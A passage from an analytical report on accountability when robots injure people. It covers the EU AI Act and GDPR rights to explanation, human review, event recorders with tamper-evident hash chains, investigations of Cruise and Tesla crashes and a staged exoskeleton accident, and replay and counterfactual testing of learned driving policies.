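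The patrol robot is also machinery, but the exclusion for Section B concerns AI that is high-risk because of product safety. The robot's face recognition is high-risk because of Annex III, so Article 86 should still apply to that function. The amended text does not state this explicitly for a single AI system that falls under both headings.

In place of the Act's own rules, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2, 2028, including requirements for logging and for reporting serious incidents to authorities. The list of requirements it must carry over includes no counterpart to Article 86.

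The right's starting date is also unclear. The Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, and the amendment did not postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk will apply only from December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then there is arguably no "high-risk AI system" for Article 86 to cover, so it would be unwise to rely on the right before that date.

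The amended Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the cut-off. According to the preamble, one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A security company could therefore keep buying an exempt model of patrol robot for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Robots receive frequent software updates, and companies and regulators are likely to disagree about which ones count as significant design changes.

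### A security robot that refuses entry

A robot that guards an office building might compare faces with a list of banned people and stop a man who resembles someone on the list. The loan model fits this case well because the man knows at once that the robot has refused him, and the operator can tell him which entry his face matched. A guard can compare the photographs, check his identity card, and let him in after a ten-minute delay. The guard can also have the error corrected at every other building that uses the list.

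The GDPR probably applies if the robot alone made the decision, especially if the man works in the building. It is stricter here than with loans because a solely automated decision based on biometric identification needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Wachter and colleagues, who also use security robots as an example, point out that these robots and predictive policing software identify threats by the same method and for the same purpose, so people have the same reason to want to understand both. They consider it dangerous to regulate algorithms, AI and robotics as if their problems were unrelated.

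Whether Article 86 applies to a robot that recognises faces depends on where the robot stands. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat face recognition as "remote", and therefore high-risk, if it identifies people without their active involvement. A robot that scans everyone crossing a lobby would meet that test, even if a sign warned them. A robot at the door would not meet it if visitors had to step up to its camera to get in. The Commission's example is a stadium entrance where cameras detect banned visitors. People turned away by the robot at the door would be entitled to an explanation under the GDPR at most, while those identified by the lobby robot could also be entitled to one under the AI Act.

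The same draft shows that a failure to notice someone seldom falls under this part of Annex III, because detecting a person's presence is different from identifying them. For example, the European Commission places thermal cameras that look for trespassers on railway tracks to prevent accidents outside the biometric category. A delivery robot's pedestrian detection does much the same job.

### Four premises about injury

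Now suppose the security robot swings round to block the man and breaks his wrist. The argument that the loan model no longer fits has four premises:

1. Nobody can reverse the harm.
2. The injured person may be a bystander who has no relationship with the company.
3. The robot chose its movement in milliseconds, so nobody could have reviewed it in time.
4. The movement was not a decision addressed to anyone.

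If all of them hold, a right to notice, explanation, review and correction gives an injured person very little.

Unlike a refusal at the door, a broken wrist cannot be reversed. But this weakens only the correction step, and only in part, because a company can still correct its account of the event and the software in its other robots. For example, an injured person could sensibly have challenged Cruise's first grading of the San Francisco accident. An explanation also has value when there is nothing to reverse. In the fictional care-robot case, Rose's family wanted answers even though she had recovered. Some loan refusals also do lasting damage, for instance when the applicant loses the chance to buy a house, and those applicants still need an explanation.

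Being a bystander makes less difference in law than in practice. GDPR rights belong to anyone whose personal data a company processes, customer or not. Under European law, the woman in San Francisco could have asked Cruise for a copy of the recordings that showed her. If Cruise had said it could not identify her in its data, she could have supplied the time and place. She would still not have received the braking commands or the software's internal records, which an injured person usually needs a court's help to get. Notice is the bigger problem because, unlike the man at the office door, a passer-by hit by a delivery robot may not know who operates it, and the operator may not know who the passer-by is.

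A robot's speed alone is little reason to rule out a review, since credit-scoring software also produces its answer in a fraction of a second. A bank employee can check a credit score before the bank acts on it, but a robot's movement takes effect at once, so a review can only happen after the injury. Engineers also made many of the important choices slowly, long before anyone was hurt, including when a Cruise taxi should pull over after a collision and when the forklift in Washington State should resume. A reviewer has plenty of time to examine choices like these.

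But those choices concerned everyone the machine might ever meet, whereas the GDPR and Article 86 both require a decision that affects a particular person. The hardest premise to answer is therefore that no decision was addressed to the injured person. The security robot tells one man that he may not enter, but a robot that injures someone may never have registered them as a person. Cruise's taxi, for example, braked for an unidentified object. The worse a robot's perception is, the weaker the argument that it decided anything about the person it hit. Omissions are even harder to treat as decisions. Rose's robot never detected her fall, so it made no choice about it.

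The law could avoid this difficulty by giving anyone injured by a robot a right to an explanation and a review, whether or not the robot had made a decision about them. Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 does so.

### What an injured person could contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should let individuals contest AI decisions. They draw on due process, the principle that someone facing a serious loss deserves a fair hearing, and want this right to supplement rules that regulate systems in advance. They classify ways of contesting a decision by whether the law sets detailed rules or only a broad standard, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also rights over the outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR is close to a broad standard, because it grants a right to contest without specifying how the company must hear the challenge or what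 grounds would require it to change the decision.

Kaminski and Urban have in mind decisions such as university admissions and loans. After an injury, the company's conclusion about what happened would be the most useful thing to contest. The child's family in Santa Monica, for example, might have wanted to challenge the starting point of Waymo's comparison with a human driver. A general standard alone would not help them much, and they would need a rule requiring the company to answer by a deadline and show the basis for its answer.

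One objection is that the right to challenge a decision puts the work on an injured person who has none of the data. A successful challenge also does not fix the other robots. Kaminski and Urban can reply that they never meant individual rights to replace regulation. Wachter and colleagues also call for further work on certification before deployment and on algorithmic auditing, which do not depend on a system being fully interpretable or on a victim coming forward.

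### Whether human reviewers correct mistakes

The right to challenge an automated decision assumes that a human reviewer improves the result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can also do harm, because they make faulty tools look acceptable and shift responsibility onto front-line staff. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

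Two experiments published in 2025 support his doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending choices with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

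In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, in up to 90% of cases.

Field evidence is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-abuse hotline who saw a computed risk score for each call. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when a technical fault had made the score wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. One likely reason is that they also had information from the call and case records, whereas participants in an experiment have only what the researchers show them.

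Another reply to Green is that these studies tested people who saw a recommendation while they were deciding and had nobody objecting to it. The reviewer of a refused loan hears from an applicant who points to a specific error and may bring proof. This task is easier, so the experiments probably understate how well such a reviewer would do. They provide less evidence about loyalty to the employer, which the interviews in Italy and Germany suggest is a real problem and which would affect any review that a company carries out itself.

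Someone reviewing an injury knows that something went wrong, while someone checking a hiring recommendation often does not. Lack of skill may not be the main weakness in injury reviews. Cruise's staff discovered within hours that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, but senior leaders left the public statement unchanged. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider human control of weapons meaningful only if it secures compliance with the law and leaves no gap in responsibility when harm occurs. By that standard, a reviewer of robot injuries would need access to the recordings and the authority to change the company's account of an accident.

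## What a robot should record, and who should investigate

Nobody can check a company's account of an injury unless the robot recorded what happened. In San Francisco, Exponent could time the accident to fractions of a second because the taxi had stored its video, laser data and wheel speeds. Almost no rules yet require makers of home or delivery robots to store comparable data.

### The ethical black box

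Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed fitting robots with an event recorder that continuously stores what the robot senses and its internal state. The recorder is called "ethical" because Winfield and colleagues consider it irresponsible for makers to put a social robot, meaning one designed to interact with people, into use without such a recorder.

Their 2022 draft standard turns the proposal into a file format with three types of record:

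- One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, with contact details.
- One works as an index and gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- All the others hold data from the robot in operation.

The operating records have fields for battery level, touch and infrared sensors, tilt, sound clips, camera stills, users' commands, the robot's replies and the state of its wireless connection. Two other fields record the position the software demanded of a motor and the position the motor reached. If the software ordered an arm to stop and the arm kept moving, comparing the two would point investigators to the motor or brake. Another field holds the robot's decision as a four-digit code, with a reason if there is one. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and logs code 0020 with the words "obstacle detected".

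Every record includes the date and the time to the millisecond. The operating records also include the robot's own clock time, which may differ from the recorder's. Once the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest operating record. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues admit that this conflicts with another use they have in mind, because a robot that answers "Why did you just do that?" would have to read its own recorder.

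The draft's main weakness is that it makes nearly everything optional. An operating record must contain its size, the times and a checksum, but it need not contain any sensor reading, motor position or decision. The robot's version and serial number are also optional, which is a serious gap for a robot with a learned policy, because investigators cannot re-run the policy without knowing which version was running. Winfield called the draft incomplete and asked for comments in *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022).

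### How often to record

The draft standard suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds by default. A robot arm moving at 2 metres a second could travel 4 metres in that time, so it could swing out, hit someone and return without leaving any trace in the position data. With 100 records a second, the arm would move only 2 centimetres between records.

Slow recording would have missed a brief stop in the San Francisco accident. Cruise's taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after it first touched the woman and set off again at 1.83 seconds. Records taken at each full second would have shown the taxi slowing down and then driving on. At 100 records a second, about five would have fallen within the stop, so investigators could have seen two separate movements and asked what started the second.

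Webb, Jirotka and colleagues note in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that aircraft recorders store key values several times a second. Robots that touch people probably need to record their joints more often than that, which would not take much memory. The humanoid Pepper has 20 motors, and storing the demanded and actual position of each one 100 times a second, at four bytes per number, produces about 1.4 gigabytes a day. A single camera at 5 megabits a second produces 54 gigabytes a day, so a recorder has to delete video sooner.

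Many car recorders save memory by keeping only the moments around a crash, which they detect from a sudden change in speed or an airbag firing. This method works less well for a care robot. In the fictional case of Rose, the robot never sensed her fall, so a recorder triggered by a detected fall would have kept nothing. Someone at the scene also needs a way to lock the recorder by hand before new data overwrite the old.

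### How chained hashes reveal tampering

The company that holds the records often has a strong interest in what they contain. The draft standard protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. This kind of checksum is good at catching accidental damage but weak against fraud, because someone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

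A stronger method uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same fingerprint. The recorder calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the latest record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. A toy version starts from zero, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the records are a robot arm's speeds in centimetres per second, and someone later changes the second record from 180 to 80 to make a blow look gentler.

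| Record | True speed | Fingerprint | Speed after tampering | Fingerprint after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 040 | 40 | 040 |
| 2 | 180 | 420 | 80 | 320 |
| 3 | 0 | 020 | 0 | 920 |

The third fingerprint changes even though nobody edited the third record. A forger could recalculate the whole chain, so the recorder should regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an insurer or a regulator. If the outsider holds 020 and the recorder now produces 920, someone has altered the data. A real fingerprint does not reveal the recorded data, so the outsider learns nothing about the household.

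A recorder that overwrites old data has to keep the fingerprint of the last record it erased, or the remaining chain has no starting point. Chaining protects only the data that were recorded. It cannot correct a faulty sensor, and it does not help when data go missing, as Tesla's did in the Benavides lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida.

### Existing recorders and logging rules

US airliners must keep the last 25 hours of flight data. The minimum for cockpit sound was two hours until 2024, when Congress ordered an increase to 25. Cars keep far less. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a car's event data recorder might hold as little as 30 seconds, but the US regulation has required only five seconds before a crash, at two samples a second. A December 2024 amendment raises this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. As issued, it gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

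UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires a different kind of device, one that lists events and stores hardly any measurements. The list includes each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, and each time the driver overrides it with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator. Times need only be accurate to within a second. The regulation leaves the retention period to national law, although a footnote mentions a capacity of 2,500 time stamps, or about six months of use.

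Two EU laws come closer to covering robots in general. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to record data on their safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. It also requires a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. It is debatable whether a learned policy that stays fixed between updates counts as self-evolving.

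IEEE 7001, a voluntary transparency standard whose drafting Winfield led, doesn't specify how long records must be kept. It grades a system from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including accident investigators, and the higher grades depend on recording decisions and the reasons for them.

| Recorder or rule | What it keeps | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flight data recorder | Flight data, several times a second | 25 hours | In force |
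| US car event data recorder | Speed, braking, accelerator and similar values | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | Amended in 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, emergencies, collisions | Set by national law | In force since 2021 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety-related decisions; software versions | 1 year; 5 years | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
| AI Act | Events that help to identify risks | At least 6 months | From December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, and August 2, 2028 for Annex I, Section A products |
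| Ethical black box | Sensors, motors, commands, decisions | Until the memory is full | Draft of 2022 |

Neither European law sets a sampling rate, so a company could keep a year of records too sparse to show the robot hitting someone. The Machinery Regulation also limits the use of the logs it requires to showing a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. It gives an injured person no right to see them.

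### Who was in control

The few events recorded under Regulation 157 are enough to show whether a person or the software was controlling the machine, which is often the first thing an investigator needs to know.

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, continued straight across a lawn and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out while using it.

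According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. This contradicted the impression that the software had been driving. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph where the limit was 30. Even when nobody overrides it, this system leaves the driver fully responsible for driving.

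Some news reports went further than the investigators. Notebookcheck wrote that the findings confirmed the driver's responsibility, although the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause and said every aspect of the crash was still under investigation. The accelerator reading could be the same whether the driver floored the pedal on purpose, mistook it for the brake or slumped onto it unconscious. Investigators need medical evidence and testimony to tell which happened. They may also ask whether Tesla should design its cars to accept full acceleration towards the end of a 30 mph street.

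Tesla published data from the crash before the investigators did. Three days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its AI work, wrote on social media that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way, reached 73 mph and kept the pedal down after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The investigators' figures, released on July 15, matched his. For the three weeks in between, the public had only the account of Tesla, which the victim's family was suing.

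Sometimes no data survive an accident. In a 2021 crash near Spring, Texas, fire destroyed a Tesla's onboard storage, InsideEVs reported. Early reports said nobody was in the driver's seat, but footage from the owner's home security camera disproved them by showing him getting in. A recorder has to survive the accident it documents, which is why aircraft recorders have armoured casings.

It is also still unclear who or what controlled a humanoid robot that allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl in Cologne, Germany, on the night of October 10 to 11, 2026. The robot, about 1.2 metres tall, was outside a fast-food restaurant at the time. According to Kronen Zeitung's *Sexueller Übergriff mit Roboter schockiert Köln* (2026), police are investigating its 16-year-old owner and his 19-year-old companion, who are suspected of livestreaming the incident. Officers seized the robot and two phones. They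 said detectives were checking how the robot had been operating and whether someone had deliberately steered it by remote control.

Police had not established who or what was controlling the robot. Rundschau Online's *Ferngesteuerter Roboter fasst 16-Jähriger auf den Ringen ans Gesäß* (2026) nevertheless called it remote-controlled in its headline. The news-agency report in AsiaOne's *Police seize robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) said the two young men were controlling it, although the headline treated this as still under investigation. In mid-October, Pandey (2026) reported in *Germany* that police were considering both remote control and a movement programmed in advance, and that neither suspect had been charged.

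Criminal lawyers and ethicists agree that the robot itself is not guilty, according to Euronews' *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026). To decide who, if anyone, is responsible, a court would need to know whether someone was steering the robot at that moment, had stored the movement earlier, or had only switched on the robot, which then moved by itself.

The ethical black box draft would not reliably settle this. It has a field for typed or spoken commands, but none for commands from a joystick or phone app, and none for who was in control. A maker could add both under a field that the draft leaves for the maker's own use. A better standard would require robots to record every change of control, with the source of the command and the software version. These entries would take up almost no memory.

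### The staged exoskeleton accident of February 2024

Few investigators have worked with a robot's event recorder, so researchers in Bristol staged an accident to see how an inquiry would go. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the accident, which volunteers acted out, and the real investigation that followed.

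The robot was an exoskeleton for the arms, made by Tribonix. It weighs 6.2 kilograms and powers the elbows to help its wearer lift up to 6 kilograms. Its recorder captured 12 values once a second and sent them wirelessly to a laptop. Four were readings from sensors that detect muscle activity in the upper arms, and two were the signals that switched on the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

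In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton in a warehouse while Mike supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike claims Paul used the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. After Mike goes home, Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and he later says the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands. A second supervisor finds him unconscious, and the paramedic struggles to treat him because the frame has gone stiff.

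Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot. The volunteers playing Mike, the second supervisor, a senior manager, the paramedic and the manufacturer's representative knew only their own parts and improvised their lines. The two investigators, led by a professor with expertise in accident investigation, arrived afterwards and knew only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed everyone and then read the data.

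The investigators soon realised they had two accidents to explain. For the scuffle, the data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the recorder, so they had low confidence in this inference. The sampling rate is another reason for caution, although the paper does not mention it. If a shove lasts half a second and the recorder takes one reading a second, there is roughly an even chance that it will miss the shove.

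The team was highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because all the values had dropped to zero when Paul fell. They were right, as the organisers had planned the power cut and made it while he was not holding a box. But on the data alone they were a little too confident, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder itself had failed. The team recognised this in the discussion afterwards and suggested adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

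The investigators made four recommendations:

- Co-workers should always keep a minimum safe distance from the wearer.
- A senior manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor should be binding.
- The exoskeleton needs a fail-safe so that it cannot freeze under load when the power fails.
- It should have an alarm that warns the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

Half of these concern how people work and could not have come from recorded data without the interviews. The investigators, neither of whom was an expert on exoskeletons, also found the data hard to interpret and wanted software that could plot the values or replay them as an animation. In hindsight, they would have read the data before the interviews to ask sharper questions, but they worried that data logs can be persuasive while giving only part of the story. Some headlines about Katy similarly relied on a single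 pedal reading.

The experiment was limited to one accident and two investigators. It was staged by people who had been promoting the recorder for years, and no second team investigated the same accident without the data. It still shows that investigators with little robotics knowledge can get useful findings from 12 numbers a second, at least when the cause is as simple as a power cut. An accident caused by a learned policy choosing the wrong movement would be much harder to investigate, since even a complete log may not explain the choice.

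### Why aviation keeps investigation and blame apart

Within weeks of the Katy crash, the victim's daughter and son-in-law had sued Tesla and the driver (ABC7 Chicago, *Family of woman killed when Tesla crashed into Texas home suing company*, 2026), and the driver faced a manslaughter charge. By then, NHTSA had also opened a special crash investigation, and the NTSB was working towards safety recommendations.

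Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from other proceedings so that staff will speak openly. Winfield and colleagues explain that airlines do the same internally by separating their safety teams from line management.

The separation also matters because looking for someone to blame tends to end an inquiry too early. A court can stop once it has found a person or company liable, but a safety investigation needs to find every cause that somebody could remove. Winfield and colleagues cite Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they did not fully control. A disciplinary hearing about the exoskeleton might have correctly concluded that Paul broke the rules by working alone, and never examined the missing fail-safe.

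Winfield and colleagues recommend using why-because analysis to find all the causes. The investigating team lists what happened and what should have happened but did not, then draws a diagram linking causes to effects. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have occurred without the earlier one. If the power had not failed, Paul could have kept hold of the box or shielded his face, so the power failure was a cause of the injury. If a supervisor had been present, the box might still have fallen, but someone would have helped him sooner. The diagram should therefore show the supervisor's absence as a cause of the delay, but possibly not of the blow.

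An inquiry that doesn't assign blame protects the company less than an injured person might fear. US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a suit for damages, but its factual findings are public and the parties can still obtain the underlying data through the court. The greater danger is an inquiry into blame with no independent safety investigation, as happened with Cruise.

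### Who could investigate robots in homes and streets

Road vehicles are the easiest case. The NTSB has investigated crashes involving automation for a decade, using methods from its work on aircraft. But it only covers transport, so it would not investigate a humanoid that hurts someone in a kitchen. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could investigate such an injury, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration could do so in a workplace, but both are regulators that can penalise companies, so a company will choose its words more carefully with them.

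Britain plans a dedicated body to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for statutory inspectors, who will try to reduce future risk without establishing blame or liability. They will have legal powers to obtain evidence, so they will not have to rely on a company's cooperation. The government intends to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The inspectors will cover only vehicles authorised to drive themselves on roads, so they will not help a resident like Rose.

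For other robots, Winfield and colleagues want existing bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Care Quality Commission, to create robot branches. A single national robot investigator would build expertise faster, but it would have to learn about hospitals, warehouses and homes from scratch. Specialist branches seem more realistic while serious cases are rare, provided they share technical staff and a record format.

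National bodies could not investigate every minor incident. Airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year, many into near misses, and finish them in days or weeks. Robot operators could do the same for a bruised shin or a near collision. After a serious injury, an outside investigator should take over, because the company has too much at stake.

Winfield and colleagues would put five people on a team: an independent lead investigator, independent experts on human–robot interaction and on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer have an interest in the result, but leaving the engineer out would be worse, judging by how much trouble the exoskeleton investigators had with the data. The NTSB handles this conflict of interest by letting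 companies such as Tesla and Waymo help establish the facts but excluding them from the analysis. It also forbids them to publicise evidence early, and in 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation for doing so.

### Objections to recording

A robot recorder in a home could store conversations, images of visitors and footage from the bathroom. An exoskeleton's muscle readings could show an employer how tired a worker is. One way to protect privacy is to encrypt the raw data, store them only briefly and only on the robot, and allow access only after an incident. American law already treats the data in a car's event recorder as the property of the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to retrieve them.

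Another suggestion is to store only what the software recognised, such as "person, 2 metres ahead", and discard the images. This protects privacy better but deletes the evidence of the robot's worst mistakes. A camera on the Cruise taxi showed the woman's legs, but the software never classified them, so a log of recognised objects would have left out the clearest sign that she was under the taxi. A short buffer of raw video therefore seems justified for robots strong enough to injure someone, perhaps with no camera recording in some rooms.

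Storage cost is a weaker objection because joint data need little memory. The draft standard is free to use, and a maker can implement it in software alone. A casing that survives fire or crushing costs more and would be hard to justify in a robot vacuum, so the requirement for one could depend on the harm a robot can do. Trained investigators are likely to be the larger expense, and the public would pay for most of them.

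Manufacturers may also fear that detailed records will reveal trade secrets. An event recorder stores the software's inputs and outputs and need not contain the learned policy. Competitors might still learn something from the list of decisions, and the draft standard partly addresses this concern by letting each maker define its own decision codes. An investigator who reads code 0020 without the accompanying reason then needs the maker's key to interpret it. Makers could deposit the key with the investigating body in advance, under a duty of confidentiality. The EU Court of Justice chose a similar solution for credit scores.

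## Why learned behaviour is hard to explain afterwards, and what reconstruction can show

A good event recorder can show that a robot's arm swung left at 2 metres a second while someone was standing there. If a learned policy produced the movement, investigators may not know why the arm moved even when they have every sensor reading, every motor command and a complete copy of the software, but they can run experiments on the copy.

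### Six kinds of difficulty

People often call learned software a "black box". The phrase covers at least six difficulties, which have different remedies.

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a court or a law can order disclosure. Cruise blacked out nearly all of two subsections of Exponent's report, including their headings. The subsections probably covered how the taxi's software interpreted the collision and what followed.

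A system's size mostly adds to the time and money needed to investigate it. A city map for driverless cars has a huge number of entries, but each can be understood on its own, so Exponent could find the mislabelled lane edge in Cruise's map.

A learned network is harder to search because its behaviour is spread over millions or billions of numbers called parameters. The same parameters that help a car brake for a child may also help it follow a bend, so an investigator cannot identify a single parameter as the faulty one.

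Feedback makes small differences grow. Each movement changes what the robot senses next, so an arm that is slightly off course at one step acts on slightly different sensor data at the next. *Do What You Say* (2025), a paper on robots that plan in words, notes that errors compound in this way over long tasks.

If a policy uses random numbers to pick a movement, the same scene can lead to a different movement on another run.

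Software updates can remove the evidence. Within days of an injury, the maker may update every robot, replacing the version that was running when the injury happened. Unless someone kept a copy, investigators can only test the newer version.

Publishing the software removes the secrecy, but the other difficulties remain. Anyone can download some of the newest driving models, but researchers who did so still had to run them through hundreds of scenes to learn whether the models' written reasons were related to their steering.

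### From separate modules to a single network

Cruise's 2023 taxi had separate modules that passed readable results to one another. The prediction module was a learned network, but it worked from a list of tracked objects and produced a forecast path for each. Exponent therefore did not need to know which parameters had produced the forecast to establish that the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian and predicted that she would clear the taxi's lane.

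End-to-end driving software replaces this chain with a single network that turns camera images into a path. It may never produce a list of objects, so an investigator who wants to know whether the car "lost track" of someone may find nothing in the recording that corresponds to a track.

Developers build vision-language-action models by training a model that already handles images and text to produce robot movements as well. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes one that estimates depth, then sketches its planned path through the scene, then generates motor commands. An investigator can at least compare that sketch with what the robot did.

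Other models generate a written reason before they act. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Two of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, generate a single sentence, for example that the car should nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left of its lane. A second component then produces the path, starting from random noise.

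| Difficulty | Separate modules | One network from camera to path | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Code, map and trained modules | The network and its training data | Also the general model underneath, often from another company |
| Scale | Several networks with limited jobs | One network for the whole task | Billions of parameters, about 10 billion in Alpamayo-1.5 |
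| Spread of behaviour | Contained within each module | From perception to steering | Also across language |
| Feedback | Through movement and object tracks | Through movement and recent images | Also through text the model has just generated |
| Randomness | Often little | Depends on the design | Possible in both the wording and the path |
| Updates | Can be limited to one module | Retraining can alter any behaviour | Also depends on changes to the general model |

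An update can greatly change how much a model's sentence affects its path. Alpamayo-1.5 and the older Alpamayo-R1 share an architecture and differ only in a last stage of training that Alpamayo-R1 did not receive. When Manalu and colleagues replaced the decision in the model's sentence with one from another scene, Alpamayo-1.5's path moved almost seven times as far as Alpamayo-R1's. Anyone who tested Alpamayo-1.5 to explain a crash by Alpamayo-R1 would therefore overestimate how much the sentence mattered.

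### Exact replay

In the first experiment, investigators feed the unaltered sensor recording into the preserved version of the software and check whether it outputs the recorded command. If it does, they have good evidence that the software produced the command and that the recording is complete enough to work with. Otherwise, the replay is missing something, such as a remote operator's instruction, a hardware fault or the software's memory of earlier moments.

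Replay also needs the original random numbers. Computers usually generate them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. Manalu and colleagues ran each scene with three fixed seeds and compared only runs that shared one. A robot's event recorder would have to store the seed, which takes a few bytes.

In Trinh, Azam and colleagues' *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a study of a simulated robot arm, repeated runs matched byte for byte. But when the researchers rebuilt the software environment around the model, its results no longer matched their stored reference, and the measured effect of one intervention shifted from 19.3 to 20.8 percentage points. Even a small difference could matter in an injury case, where the question may be whether an arm passed 2 centimetres in front of someone's face or hit it. The maker therefore needs to preserve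 the supporting software, and preferably the same type of processor, along with the policy.

A perfect replay still explains nothing. It gives investigators a reliable starting point for changing one thing at a time.

### Changing one thing

In counterfactual re-simulation, investigators re-run a recorded incident with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. They might remove a parked van, move a pedestrian half a metre or substitute an older version of the software.

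The simplest version covers only the robot's immediate response. A fuller version also simulates what happens after the robot carries out its new choice. This is more informative after an injury, but it requires assumptions about how other people would react. If a delivery robot stops earlier, the cyclist behind it may swerve, and the recording cannot show which way. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their tests, which are of the simpler kind, miss compounding errors and the reactions of others.

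Even removing one object from a video takes care. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate the results of three editing tools, then chose the tool that also removed shadows, reflections and glare. They still discarded scenes in which the edit had left a clue, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. An investigator removing the Nissan from the San Francisco recording would also have to alter the laser data and keep it consistent with the video for several seconds.

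If removing the van changes the path, the van affected how this version of the software behaved in this scene. The test does not show how the software classified the van, or whether it responded to the van itself or to its shadow on the road.

### Attribution and probing

Input attribution ranks the parts of the input by their influence on the action. Investigators can cover part of an image and measure how far the robot's path shifts, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Some researchers also look at attention, which measures how strongly the network draws on each part of its input, but heavy attention to one part does not prove that that part changed the action.

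*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful definition of influence. An object is "active" if removing it from the preceding two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is "dormant" if it has no effect now but a single realistic change could give it one within half a second. Anything else in view is a "distractor". A green light the car is driving through is active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, and a van parked out of the way is a distractor.

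The definition of "dormant" counts only changes that the object could make by itself. It covers a pedestrian who might step into the road, but not one who could get there only if another car threw her. A reviewer who applied the definition mechanically to the San Francisco case could miss the second risk, which is the one that occurred.

Attribution can also expose a misleading explanation. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with and without certain inputs. Removing information about the car's own motion and its route made planning much worse, while removing the written reasoning made little difference. The models' attention patterns were consistent with this result.

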